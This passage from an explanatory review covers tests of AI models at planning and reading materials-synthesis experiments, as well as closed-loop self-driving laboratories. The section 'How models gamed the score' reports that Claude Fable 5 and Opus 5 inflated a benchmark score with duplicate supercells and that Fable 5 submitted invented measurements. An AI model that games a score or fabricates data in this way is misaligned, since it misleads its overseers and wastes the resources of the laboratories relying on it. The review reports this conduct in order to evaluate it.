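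Laboratory experience might supply some of that intuition, as Fedus would expect. It seems less likely to fix weak rigour, which is also a problem in purely theoretical projects. Low scores can also reflect faulty tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts regrade models' answers. They found that some evaluations were broken and that models had nearly mastered some leading benchmarks.

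Proposing a material and knowing how to make it also remain separate skills. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test of seven models by the start-up Discovered Materials, every model found new materials by calculation, but only one proposal came with a plausible way to make it.

### What better reasoning can get from old data

Sun and David's review is pessimistic about training models on old recipes, but it contains the best example of learning something new from them. Sun guessed that a recipe with round numbers and common precursors had probably worked on the first try, while an odd one had taken many attempts. Sorting the recipes this way led to a paper on Sr₂FeMoO₆, an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. Chemists could not get a pure product by heating the usual three precursors together, but they succeeded by first making a strontium iron oxide and then adding the molybdenum.

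DFT energies from the Materials Project explained why. When strontium and molybdenum oxides react first, they form SrMoO₄, which uses up 93% of the energy available for the whole reaction. Making the strontium iron oxide first uses about a quarter, so plenty is left to drive the last step. Sun and David found 20 more recipes in the collection with the same pattern.

The group then used a robotic laboratory to make 35 known oxides in both ways, and the high-energy intermediate often gave the better result. Several of the best precursors do not appear in the collection, so a model that copied the collection's recipes would probably not have proposed them. The A-Lab later used the idea to choose follow-up experiments. The idea is less reliable for sulfides and for compounds made only of metals.

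Here the old data were enough to suggest the hypothesis, but experiments were needed to test it. In 2024, Sun and David thought human experts would have to find such principles for the foreseeable future, partly because language models had no access to reaction energies. That reason is out of date, since agents can now search databases and run calculations. It is less certain whether they notice odd recipes. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models extended known results but consistently failed to recognize when a result contradicted their hypothesis.

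Better reasoning can also expose unreliable reports. Leeman's group and Juelsholt both challenged published claims by reanalysing the diffraction patterns, without making a new sample. An AI system that could do this reliably for thousands of papers would reduce the number of mistaken claims in the literature, at least where researchers have published their raw data.

It can also reduce the number of experiments. In the battery example, repeating the recipe from report B would only produce another value near 0.1. Firing one pellet at 1100 °C and measuring it in dry gas would test the effects of both firing and moisture. Sun and David report that the A-Lab's follow-up program, which uses reaction energies, finds good recipes more efficiently than statistical methods that don't use the physics.

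Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data on materials are too scarce, and synthesis too complex, for the approach that worked with images and language, and that AI has to be combined with chemical insight. If they are right, even a company with a laboratory could make the mistake of expecting a large amount of data to replace an understanding of the reactions.

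### Confirming a result and training on it

The first of the two claims in the founders' argument is that people need experiments to confirm that a material exists and works. Hardly anyone disputes this, and the record of failed predictions supports it. Fedus imagines a superintelligent system that has read everything and has several theories that fit the evidence. It would still have to run a test to find out which is true.

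The other claim is that the results must also train the model, and neither this example nor Cubuk's person in a room shows this. A model can use the result of one experiment to choose the next without itself changing, much as a chemist can follow up a result in a notebook. Repeated experiments require access to a laboratory, but it could belong to someone else.

The direct evidence for training on experiments comes mainly from the studies by Jia's and Raccuglia's groups, which used small models, each for one family of compounds. Periodic Labs has released Periodic Neon, a model trained partly on the company's own laboratory data, but its task is to read diffraction patterns, not to discover materials.

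Physical experiments also produce training scores slowly. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that rate, 10,000 scored attempts would take about 16 months, while a proof checker could score as many in a day. Bisht and colleagues recommend using scientific simulations to score models in training instead. That would be much faster, but the models would learn the simulations' errors, including those of DFT. Fedus describes a compromise in which the company also uses simulations and corrects them against its experiments.

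Cubuk says that measurements from a real laboratory are hard for a model to cheat, but this is truer of some measurements than others. The company's main goal is a better superconductor. The temperature at which a sample starts to superconduct is fairly easy to measure and depends more on the crystal than on its defects. It is much harder to establish whether a sample contains the intended compound. If the A-Lab had used its original software to score a model, the model would have been rewarded for samples the software misread, and training would have taught it to make more of them.

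Researchers could test the stronger claim by training one copy of a model on a laboratory's results and letting a second copy only read those results as it works. Both copies would then try to make compounds from a family neither had seen, with the same number of experiments each.

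## How well do language models plan and read experiments?

To be useful in a laboratory, a language model has to write recipes that people or robots can follow and identify the resulting material from measurements. Researchers tested both skills in 2026, and the results of the two main tests of recipe writing seem to conflict. In one, a model did about as well as a trained chemist. In the other, seven models proposed more than 500 new materials but wrote only one plausible recipe.

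### A chemist and a model write recipes for the same oxides

In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University had a chemist and a language model write recipes for the same compounds, then followed the recipes. The compounds were Ruddlesden–Popper oxides, which are layered compounds with the formula Aₙ₊₁BₙO₃ₙ₊₁. They contain slabs of perovskite (ABO₃), each n layers thick, separated by thin layers of a rock-salt oxide (AO). With strontium and titanium, n = 1 gives Sr₂TiO₄, n = 2 gives Sr₃Ti₂O₇, and an infinitely thick slab is ordinary SrTiO₃.

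Chemists know many members of this family and can guess at others. The group argues that if two metals are known to form both the perovskite and the rock-salt oxide, they will probably form at least one layered compound in between. Chemists had already reported 12 of the 21 targets, but not the other nine.

One chemist wrote all the human recipes. The model got a short request, such as one to design a synthesis procedure for barium cerium oxide (BaCeO₃). The laboratory carried out each recipe twice, following only the written text, and examined the products with X-ray diffraction (XRD). If both recipes for a target failed, the chemist and the model received the results and each wrote another. Targets that gave unidentified diffraction peaks also went into this second round, to isolate whatever had caused the peaks.

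For BaCeO₃, both recipes used barium carbonate and cerium oxide. The chemist's recipe heated them at 900 °C in flowing oxygen, then at 1000 °C if the product was impure. The model's recipe heated them at 900–1000 °C in air, then at 1200–1400 °C, and raised the temperature two to three times as fast. It also included a crucible and two ways of grinding the powder, which the chemist left out. Both recipes gave pure BaCeO₃. Bassen and colleagues conclude that the compound is so stable that a wide range of conditions will produce it.

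### How large is the difference?

The counts in this table are the ones that reproduce the published percentages and error bars for the 21 targets.

| Targets | Chemist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Known compounds, round one | 20 of 24 trials (83 ± 8%) | 18 of 24 (75 ± 9%) |
| Unreported compounds, round one | 3 of 18 (17 ± 9%) | 4 of 18 (22 ± 10%) |
| Known compounds, both rounds together | 22 of 28 (79 ± 8%) | 20 of 28 (71 ± 9%) |
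| Unreported compounds, both rounds together | 8 of 36 (22 ± 7%) | 5 of 36 (14 ± 6%) |

The error bars are standard errors, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of trials. For 20 successes in 24 trials, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. With so few trials, the results for known compounds are compatible with the chemist being about 15 points worse than the model or about 30 points better. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula is for independent trials and the two trials of a recipe usually had the same result.

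The whole first-round gap on known compounds comes from one target, LaNiO₃. Its nickel atoms each give up three electrons, which takes more oxygen than an ordinary firing provides. The chemist used a molten-salt technique that the group had recently developed, and it worked in both trials. The model suggested a standard solid-state recipe, which failed. A chemist who didn't know the new technique might have failed too.

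The paper's second-round success rates count attempts from both rounds, and most of the targets retried in the second round had failed with both recipes in the first. Three of the four rates therefore fell, while the chemist's rate on unreported compounds rose from 17% to 22%. Only two known compounds needed a second attempt. La₄Ni₃O₁₀ had formed with neither recipe because the temperature and oxygen pressure were too low, and both the chemist and the model corrected this. Neither could make Sm₂CoO₄, for which the only published method is to melt the material with a laser under argon.

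Bassen and colleagues write that the chemist outperformed the model at finding new phases in the second round. The counts for that round alone work out to five successes in 18 trials for the chemist and one in 18 for the model. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six. The chemist may have been better, but the study is too small to show it.

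### What counted as success

A recipe for a known compound counted as a success if XRD detected any of the target. The chemist's and the model's recipes for La₃Ni₂O₇ therefore both succeeded, although it was not the main phase in either product. The Florida group required the target to be the largest phase, so it would have counted both as failures.

The standard for unreported targets was looser, and a trial succeeded if it gave evidence of any new phase, whether or not it was the intended one. Montoya's calcium ruthenate counted as a discovery by a similar standard. All seven successes in the first round came from two targets, Ba₂TbO₄ and Ba₂CeO₄, whose products had peaks that the group could not match to a known compound. The group worked out the size and shape of the unit cell that would explain each set of peaks, but not the positions of the atoms, and left both structures as a challenge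 for other researchers to predict. The chemist and the model each found signs of something new for the same two of the nine targets, but neither demonstrably made any of the nine intended compounds.

The repeated trials also revealed problems with the recipes. In the second round, the model offered more than one way to make Ba₂CeO₄. The laboratory used a solid-state reaction in one trial and a molten salt in the other, and only the solid-state reaction succeeded. The chemist's first recipe for the same compound also succeeded once and failed once, with the same text both times. Bassen and colleagues suspect that small differences in furnace temperature, humidity or the quality of the starting chemicals caused the different results. This supports Fedus's point that written recipes leave out details that matter.

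The group asked several newer models for recipes and compared their maximum temperatures with the chemist's, but did not test the recipes in the furnace. For Ba₂TbO₄, every model was within 100 °C of the chemist. The new phase had formed at temperatures from 1125 to 1360 °C, so Bassen and colleagues think each model would probably have found it. For BaCeO₃, GPT-5.2 suggested a much higher temperature than the chemist. Comparing temperatures could not have caught the earlier model's failure with LaNiO₃, which involved oxygen.

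### The compound that came from the crucible

The study did produce one well-established new compound, by accident. In the second round, the group wanted single crystals of the unknown phase from the Ba₂TbO₄ experiments. The chemist's recipe was a flux growth, in which crystals form in a molten salt that acts as a solvent. The ingredients were barium carbonate, potassium carbonate and terbium oxide, in a platinum crucible. The barium carbonate reacted with the crucible instead of the terbium oxide, and crystals of Ba₃PtO₅ formed.

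Bassen and colleagues determined the structure of Ba₃PtO₅ by X-ray diffraction on a single crystal, which gives much stronger evidence than a powder pattern. In a perovskite, each B atom sits inside an octahedron of six oxygen atoms, and the octahedra share corners in all three directions. In the layered relatives, the octahedra connect only within sheets. In Ba₃PtO₅ they form chains, and chemists already knew of a related structure with isolated octahedra. The group describes this sequence with the formula (AX)ₘ(ABX₃)ₚ, where X is oxygen or a similar element. With m = 2 and p = 1, the formula gives 2 BaO + BaPtO₃, or Ba₃PtO₅. The new compound fills the gap between sheets and isolated octahedra, so it may help chemists look for others of the same type.

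The paper's abstract credits the discovery to a collaboration between the chemists and the model, but the model's part was small. The unidentified peaks that prompted the second attempt appeared in both the model's and the chemist's first-round Ba₂TbO₄ samples. The successful recipe was the chemist's, and nobody had intended to make a platinum compound.

A second accident followed when someone cleaned a platinum crucible with hydrochloric acid, as usual, and left the acid to evaporate. It deposited crystals of a hydrated barium platinum chloride, which the group also identified. The cleaning step was not in any recipe, so a robot that carried out only the written steps would have missed this compound, and a model that read only those steps could not have explained where it came from.

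### Five hundred dielectrics and one recipe

In Material Discovery Bench, models had to choose the materials as well as the recipes. Discovered Materials, the start-up that published it in August 2026, wants insulators that conduct heat well. Computer chips waste much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, but the insulating layers in a stack trap heat.

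A proposed material had to pass several computed tests at once:

- thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin
- dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly the material responds to an electric field, below 10
- Young's modulus, or stiffness when stretched, of at least 20 gigapascals (GPa)
- shear modulus, or stiffness when twisted, of at least 6 GPa
- dynamic stability, meaning that small vibrations do not push the atoms out of place

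A crystal that passes the last test may still not be the most stable outcome at its composition, because that depends on its distance from the convex hull.

The models worked on their own for long stretches, each using 30 to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. All seven models found materials that passed, with averages ranging from 4.0 per run for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.3 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The company counts more than 500 previously unknown materials in total.

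Each proposal also needed a recipe for making the material as a thin film. Specialists in thin-film deposition, from PhD holders to professors, wrote the grading criteria. A language model then graded each recipe against those criteria, and the specialists reviewed and calibrated the grading. The table shows the results for four of the models tested.

| Model | Materials found per run | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Could try, unlikely to work | Plausible |
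|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 224 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 163 | 143 | 20 | 0 |

Of these 510 recipes, 91% were critically flawed, meaning a reviewer would not attempt them. Usually, the recipe had no reasonable way to form the intended phase. Some recipes from Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would have been dangerous to try.

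These verdicts are a grader's predictions and could be wrong in either direction. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced an earlier system of this kind and reported strong agreement between the model's grades and those of experts. This agreement is useful, but experts are also unsure which recipes will work. The chemist at Johns Hopkins, who knew the family of compounds well, failed to make the intended compound in every attempt at an unreported target.

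Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe and has not announced a result. The company uses AI to search for new materials, so it has an incentive to make its models look productive. That makes its admission that almost none of the recipes are usable more persuasive than its count of 500 discoveries. The leaderboard stops at the GPT-5.6 generation, so later models such as GPT-6 Astra may score higher.

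### How models gamed the score

On an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by building larger and larger supercells of one compound of hydrogen and carbon. A supercell describes a crystal with a box that holds two or more repeats of its pattern instead of one. It contains more atoms and looks different in a data file, but the crystal is the same. The program that checked for novelty compared only the boxes, so it didn't recognize them as the same crystal. Opus 5 did the same thing 10 times on one run. A program that first reduced every crystal to its smallest repeating box would have caught the duplicates from both models.

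Fable 5 also made up data. The instructions asked for measured thermal conductivities, meaning values from a simulation the model had run, and stated that the grader would recalculate them. In one run, the model still made 15 submissions in a row with invented values. In its notes, it planned to work through a series of thin, diamond-like sheets of carbon and hydrogen, because each new composition would add another candidate scoring about 0.74. The variations were real, but the plan was to collect points from small changes to one idea.

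The OpenAI models did less of this, according to Discovered Materials, though their output became confused during long runs.

People have produced similar inflation by accident. GNoME's count of stable structures, for example, shrank once its developers compared the structures with one another. Here, by contrast, the models were working towards a score and found ways to raise it without producing more materials. A laboratory that pays for every synthesis would lose money on each undetected duplicate.

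### Why the two tests seem to disagree

The Johns Hopkins chemists used powders, and most of their targets were oxides that chemists had made many times. The precursors are cheap, stable chemicals, and a model can learn the standard solid-state procedure from thousands of published examples. A recipe can also be quite imprecise and still work, as with BaCeO₃.

Discovered Materials asked for recipes for thin films of compounds that models had just invented. A film grows on a surface, often from a gas, so the recipe has to specify a deposition method, suitable precursors, a machine and the conditions inside it. The film also has to form in the intended structure instead of a more stable one. There may be no published recipe for any closely related compound. A single attempt takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars, so a reviewer deciding whether a recipe is worth attempting sets a higher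 standard than a chemist who accepts any trace of the target in a powder.

The two tests' results look more alike for new compounds alone. The Johns Hopkins group could not confirm that its model's recipes made any of the nine unreported targets, and the models in Material Discovery Bench wrote one plausible recipe across about 500 new compounds. Both tests suggest that models can write working recipes for familiar compounds, but neither shows that their recipes can reliably produce a new compound on purpose.

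However, the chemist at Johns Hopkins did no better on the new compounds. Material Discovery Bench has no such comparison, because no specialist wrote recipes for the same 500 materials. Some of those materials may be impossible to make by any method, in which case the mistake was to propose them. Chemists avoid some of these mistakes by considering the recipe when they choose which material to make. The Johns Hopkins group chose its family of compounds partly because it expected the missing members to exist and be simple to make.

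### Reading the result

A model learns little from even a good recipe if it cannot identify what formed. The dispute over the A-Lab was mostly about misread diffraction patterns. According to 机器之心, Periodic Labs had a related problem soon after it set up its small laboratory, when its scientists and engineers reported that they could not make sense of all the data and needed help.

The company's first model, Periodic Neon, released in September 2026, is a response to this. It has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. After the model's general training, the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret XRD patterns. It scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic Labs built. This is an example of laboratory data improving a model at a laboratory task, but the company's benchmark may resemble the training data more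 closely than another laboratory's samples would.

*AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) is an outside test of general-purpose models, with 100 questions about diffraction and 34 complete analyses of measured X-ray and neutron patterns. Each analysis requires the model to read the data, run the refinement software, adjust the fit step by step, and write a report. Ten recent models averaged 61.9 out of 100 on the questions and 53.7 on the analyses. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1 overall. Models' scores on the questions and the analyses were only moderately correlated (0.56).

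Models did best at reviewing the history of a refinement and deciding whether to accept the result. They did much worse at choosing the next step, measuring how much of each phase a sample contains, and indexing (working out the size and shape of the unit cell from the positions of the peaks). Indexing matters most when the sample matches nothing in a database, as with the two unknown phases at Johns Hopkins. These scores suggest that current models would be more reliable at checking someone else's analysis than at doing the analysis alone.

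### Why a good fit can be wrong

Refinement programs measure the mismatch between a calculated pattern and the data with a number called R_wp:

R_wp = 100 √( Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ w y² )

Here y is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷ is the calculated intensity, and w is a weight equal to the inverse square of the measurement uncertainty. For a detector that counts X-rays, w is about 1/y. A lower score means a closer fit, but Wu and Sun warn that a wrong structure fitted to poor data can score better than an excellent structure fitted to precise data.

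In a made-up example with 100 measured points, the background is 10,000 counts everywhere and an impurity adds 100 counts at ten of the points. Random noise contributes about 100 to the upper sum in R_wp, and leaving the impurity out of the model adds only about 10 more. The lower sum is about 1,001,000, so R_wp is 1.05%. Including the impurity would lower it only to 1.00%.

Now suppose the background is 100 counts, a peak rises 10,000 counts above it at ten points, and the chemist has the right structure but has made the peak 3% too low. The error adds about 89 to the upper sum, the lower sum is about 110,000, and R_wp is 4.1%. The model with the right structure has an R_wp four times that of the model that missed a whole phase, because the high background in the earlier example hides the impurity and increases the lower sum.

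Wu and Sun's software therefore checks each step in other ways. If all the peaks are shifted by about the same amount, for example, the model can propose correcting the instrument's zero point, but must first predict how much the shift will shrink. The program then tests the prediction and can reject the step even if R_wp improves. It also forbids adjusting the share of each element on a site at the same time as the strength of the atoms' vibrations, because the two can compensate for each other. This trade-off is behind the disagreement over how much tantalum was in MatterGen's sample. Removing any of the system's six parts lowered the models' scores.

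### Mixtures and real samples

Powders from a furnace are often mixtures, which are much harder to read. Peaks from different phases overlap, a strong phase can hide a weak one, and nobody knows in advance how many phases there are. *PhaseMatcher* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialized neural network for this problem. The network predicts one phase at a time until it predicts that the list is complete, an approach borrowed from language models, which predict one word at a time.

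Older programs identify the strongest phase, subtract its pattern, and look for the next phase in what remains. If two phases contribute 60 and 20 units to the same peak, such a program may assign all 80 to the first and erase the evidence of the second. PhaseMatcher goes back to the original pattern after each new identification and divides the intensity again among all the phases found so far.

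| Phases in the mixture | PhaseMatcher, simulated patterns | Repeated database matching, simulated patterns | PhaseMatcher, mixtures of measured mineral patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 54% | 99% |
| 2 | 92% | 26% | 94% |
| 3 | 85% | 8% | 83% |
| 4 | 71% | 2% | 67% |

The percentages show how often a method named every phase correctly and added no others. PhaseMatcher is a large improvement, but it still gets about three in ten four-phase mixtures wrong. The test is also easier than laboratory work. Peng and colleagues made the mineral mixtures by adding measured patterns of pure minerals, and the test mixtures contained the same minerals as the training set, with different distortions.

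PhaseMatcher also can't name a crystal that isn't in its library. For the simulated patterns, the library holds 135,258 structures from the Materials Project, whose calculated crystals are ordered. If a furnace produces a disordered version of one of them, the program may mistake it for the ordered crystal, as the A-Lab's software did.

Measured patterns from ordinary laboratories are harder still. Yu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction*, tested Gan Jiang, a language-model agent that runs several specialized diffraction programs. Without knowing which elements were present, it correctly identified 96% of single-phase samples in a set based on the Materials Project, 82% in a set of measured minerals, and 41% in opXRD, a collection of experimental patterns from research laboratories. The best competing method identified 58%, 58% and 26%, respectively.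 In practice a chemist knows which elements went into the sample and can rule out most wrong answers, so these figures probably understate how well such an agent would do in a laboratory. Even so, the drop from the Materials Project set to opXRD suggests that accuracy measured only on simulated data can overstate accuracy on laboratory patterns.

Gan Jiang improved its refinements without changing its language model, which is relevant to Fedus and Cubuk's claim that experimental results must train the model. When an analysis fails, the agent diagnoses the failure, rewrites its own instructions and code, and tests the new version before using it. On patterns it had not used for practice, the rewritten instructions gave better refinements than the original expert-written ones in all three refinement programs that Yu and colleagues tried. Periodic Labs instead trained its model on laboratory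 data. Gan Jiang's and Neon's scores come from different benchmarks, so they do not show which approach works better for reading patterns.

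## What does feedback from a laboratory add?

In a closed loop, the result of each experiment guides the choice of the next. Researchers call a system a self-driving laboratory when software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of the work. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Eve, a drug discovery system, established this design. The A-Lab used a closed loop only to plan new recipes after the first ones had failed.

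A group has to compare the feedback loop with experiments chosen in some other way to measure what feedback adds. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), Adesiji, Wang and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, only 40% of which reported a direct effort to measure performance.

### How a loop chooses an experiment

Most loops repeat four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried experiment, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty.
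2. Give every candidate experiment a score that depends on both numbers.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score, or the top few if the furnace holds several samples.
4. Add the results to the data and return to step 1.

This method is called Bayesian optimization. The model is often a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried experiment from the results of similar ones. Its predictions become less certain the more an experiment differs from those already run. Some groups instead train several neural networks and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

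A common score is the expected improvement. It is the average amount by which the new result would beat the best one so far, counting zero whenever it falls short:

EI = (μ − y*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − y*)/σ

Here y* is the best result so far, μ is the predicted result, and σ is the uncertainty. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve's area to the left of z.

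Suppose the best value so far is 10 and the loop has two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted result | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 3 |
| z | 2.5 | −0.17 |
| Chance of beating 10 | 99% | 43% |
| Average gain when it does | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Expected improvement | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The loop tests B because it has a fair chance of giving a large gain, even though it will probably turn out worse than the current best. A is almost certain to give a gain, but a small one. If B's uncertainty were below about 1.8, the loop would choose A. The choice therefore depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty. If the model is overconfident, the loop keeps testing materials similar to those it has already tested.

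The result for B also changes the scores of similar experiments. Suppose candidate C started with the same prediction and uncertainty as B, and the model assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If measurement error is negligible, C's prediction moves by 0.8 times the difference between B's measured and predicted values, and C's uncertainty falls from 3 to 3 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.8. A is unlike B, so its prediction stays the same.

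| After testing B | B measures 6.5 | B measures 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Best result so far | 10 | 12 |
| New prediction for C | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| Expected improvement of C | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Expected improvement of A | 0.50 | Almost zero |
| Next experiment | A | C |

Even a failed experiment is useful, because it stops the loop from testing more of B's neighbours. The model that learns is small and fitted to a single problem. A successful loop is therefore evidence that feedback helps a search, but not evidence for Fedus and Cubuk's hope that the same results would make a general language model a better scientist.

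### How much faster is a loop?

Researchers usually express the benefit as an acceleration factor. They pick a level of performance and divide the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach it by the number the loop needs. If random choices take 60 experiments and the loop takes 10, the factor is 6.

Adesiji and colleagues list 33 published factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. The factors seem larger when the loop has more settings to adjust, and they also vary with the reference strategy.

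| Reference strategy | Number of factors | Median factor |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 5 |
| A grid or another evenly spread design | 6 | 35 |
| A different algorithm | 6 | 6.5 |
| Human choice | 2 | 1.3 |

These studies tackled different problems, so the reference strategy is only one possible reason for the differences. One of the two human entries compares people with random choice and doesn't involve a loop. In the other, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best synthesis temperature in a simulated problem, and the loop needed ten.

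A weak reference strategy inflates the factor because it wastes experiments that no chemist would run. If a fraction p of all possible recipes is good enough, the chance that n random recipes all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1%, random choice needs about 69 experiments, so a loop that needs 15 has an acceleration factor of 4.6. But if a chemist knows from experience that nine-tenths of the recipes won't work, for example because the temperature is too low, p is 10% among the rest, and random choice there needs only about seven experiments. Compared with that, the same loop has an acceleration factor of about 0.5, meaning it is about half as fast as random choice among the recipes the chemist hasn't ruled out.

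The factor also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. One group used a loop to search for the toughest design of a small printed structure and compared the loop with a grid of 600 designs. The factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best result and about 56 when the target was the loop's best result.

The fairest comparison in the review tested the loop against 50 expert chemists, using existing data on the yield of an organic reaction with ten variables to set. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the loop's average was better, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. Feedback seems to help most once the first few experiments have given the loop enough data, and before the search has covered most of the possibilities. Across the studies that compared loops with random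 choice, the loop's lead peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable.

Only seven of the 33 factors come from two real series of experiments. Nineteen come from replaying old data, where the loop can choose only experiments already run, and seven come from simulations. None of the 33 measures how quickly a loop makes a compound that nobody has made before. That is probably harder, because most recipes may give none of the compound and so no information about which recipe to try next. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, a loop needed more experiments to find a narrow peak than a broad one, and noisy measurements made this much worse.

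### The search for superconductors

A superconductor carries current without resistance below a critical temperature. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (Pogue, New and colleagues, 2022) describes a search at Johns Hopkins University in which people made all the samples. The group trained an ensemble of neural networks on the formulas and critical temperatures of 16,304 materials, then used it to classify compounds in the Materials Project and OQMD databases. The group kept the compounds that the networks placed in the highest class, with critical temperatures of at least 20 kelvin, and dropped any too similar to the training data.

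Experts then chose what to make. In one round the networks proposed 190 candidate superconductors, of which 39 were on the convex hull and 83 were within 0.05 eV per atom of it. The experts favoured stable compounds and ones that chemists had already made, because if such a sample did not superconduct, the reason was probably the compound itself rather than a failed synthesis. They also favoured metals, because the networks gave too high a score to insulators that could never superconduct.

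The chemists checked each sample with X-ray diffraction and measured its response to a magnetic field, which a superconductor expels. They added the results, including the failures, to the training data and retrained the networks. After testing fewer than 100 compounds over four cycles, they reported one new superconductor and five that were already known but missing from the training data.

Pogue and colleagues say that feedback more than doubled the success rate. They compare their results with a large expert-led search by other researchers, which succeeded with about 3% of more than 1,000 compounds. Six successes in fewer than 100 is more than double that rate, but the group counted a prediction as a success if small changes in composition would make the material superconduct. Five of the six successes were rediscoveries of known compounds, which leaves one new success. Of those five,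 only CuRh₂S₄ superconducts without such changes or special treatment. The evidence for CsFe₂Se₃ is that related compounds superconduct under very high pressure.

The claim of a new superconductor is also uncertain. Samples of zirconium, indium and nickel gave a signal at about 9 kelvin, which no known compound of these elements seemed to explain. The samples were mixtures, and the group did not establish which phase produced the signal. They suspected a phase other than ZrNi₂In, because a nearly pure sample of that compound gave only a weak signal. Another group had reported no superconductivity in ZrNi₂In in 1999, but some of its members presented a poster in 2004 that gave a critical temperature of 9 kelvin. The experts, not the networks, had added ZrNi₂In to the search because it has the same structure as a predicted compound. The journal version, *Closed-loop superconducting materials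 discovery* (Pogue, New and colleagues, 2023), no longer has "novel" in its title.

The feedback's contribution is hard to judge because the group ran no parallel search without it. All five rediscoveries came in the second cycle or later, as one would expect if feedback helped, but five is a small number, and the experts were learning from the results too. Bassen and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, later wrote that uniformly collected experimental data had been central to the search's success.

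### Learning to make a film

Many loops look for better settings for a material that chemists already know how to make. For example, Ada, a self-driving laboratory in the review by Adesiji and colleagues, adjusts the recipe for palladium films to balance their conductivity against the heating temperature.

Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing like a chemist*, instead used a loop to make Rb₃BiI₆, a compound of rubidium, bismuth and iodine for which they found no earlier report. They put a solution on a spinning glass plate and heated the resulting film for ten minutes. The loop adjusted five settings: the spin speed, the concentration, the temperature, the ratio of the two solvents and the ratio of the two salts.

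A special camera recorded the light reflected by each point on the film. Software used these recordings to score how much of the glass the film covered, how uniform it was, and how pure it seemed. Scoring a film took less than ten minutes, so measurement did not delay the loop.

The group ran two versions. In one, a small language model read papers on related materials, chose a range for each setting, and proposed 12 starting recipes. In the other, a standard method spread 12 recipes evenly over wider ranges. The chemists made each recipe three times, which gave 36 starting films per version. Both versions then used the same Bayesian optimization for three more rounds.

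Nine of the 36 films made from the language model's recipes were on the Pareto front, compared with three of the other 36. A film is on the Pareto front if no other film is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The version that began with the language model's recipes stayed ahead to the end, and its best film had a higher total score than the other version's best.

Both versions received feedback, so this comparison measures the value of prior knowledge instead. Some of the advantage may also come from the narrower ranges, since the two versions searched different sets of recipes. Sheng and colleagues note this, and also that they ran each version only once, so they cannot tell the advantage from chance. Still, the result fits the arithmetic above, in which a chemist who rules out most of the recipes saves more experiments than a loop does.

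The purity score shows how feedback can steer a loop toward the wrong material. A pure semiconductor absorbs light only at energies above its band gap. The group did not assume that it knew the gap of Rb₃BiI₆, so the software rewarded any film with one sharp gap outside the range of a likely impurity, Rb₃Bi₂I₉. A pure film of some other compound could therefore score just as well, and the loop would then optimize for that compound instead.

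The group used diffraction to check one of the best films. The pattern fits a cubic unit cell of the expected size, with minor peaks from Rb₃Bi₂I₉. But the fitting method gives only the size and shape of the cell, not the positions of the atoms. The group did not rule out every other compound of the three elements, and they call the identification provisional. They don't expect the material to be useful in solar cells.

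Ba₃PtO₅, from the recipe trial by Bassen and colleagues, is better established as a new compound. Feedback from the first round led the chemists to try growing crystals, but the platinum in the compound came from the crucible by accident.

### A loop with 352 samples

The Berkeley group has since built a version of the A-Lab inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, for materials that react with air. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solids that conduct lithium ions and could replace the liquid in batteries. Every target had a structure called spinel and contained lithium, other metals and a halogen such as chlorine.

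OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the experiments in three roles:

- One agent looked for surprising results, proposed an explanation for each, and designed an experiment to test it. This agent could change both the composition and the temperature.
- Another looked for patterns across many samples and applied them to untried compositions.
- From the 290th sample on, a third agent took over from the pattern-finding one. It chose from a list of 40 compositions that a Bayesian optimization program had proposed, and could make small changes to them.

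GPT-5 read the growing set of results as text before each round. The group did not retrain the model, so this is a test of feedback without training.

The campaign produced 352 samples and covered 72% of the 171 possible pairs of the 19 metals. A sample counted as a success if it was mostly spinel and its conductivity was above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre. Among the samples the agents proposed, the success rate rose from 1.33% in the first 75 to 5.33% in the last 75.

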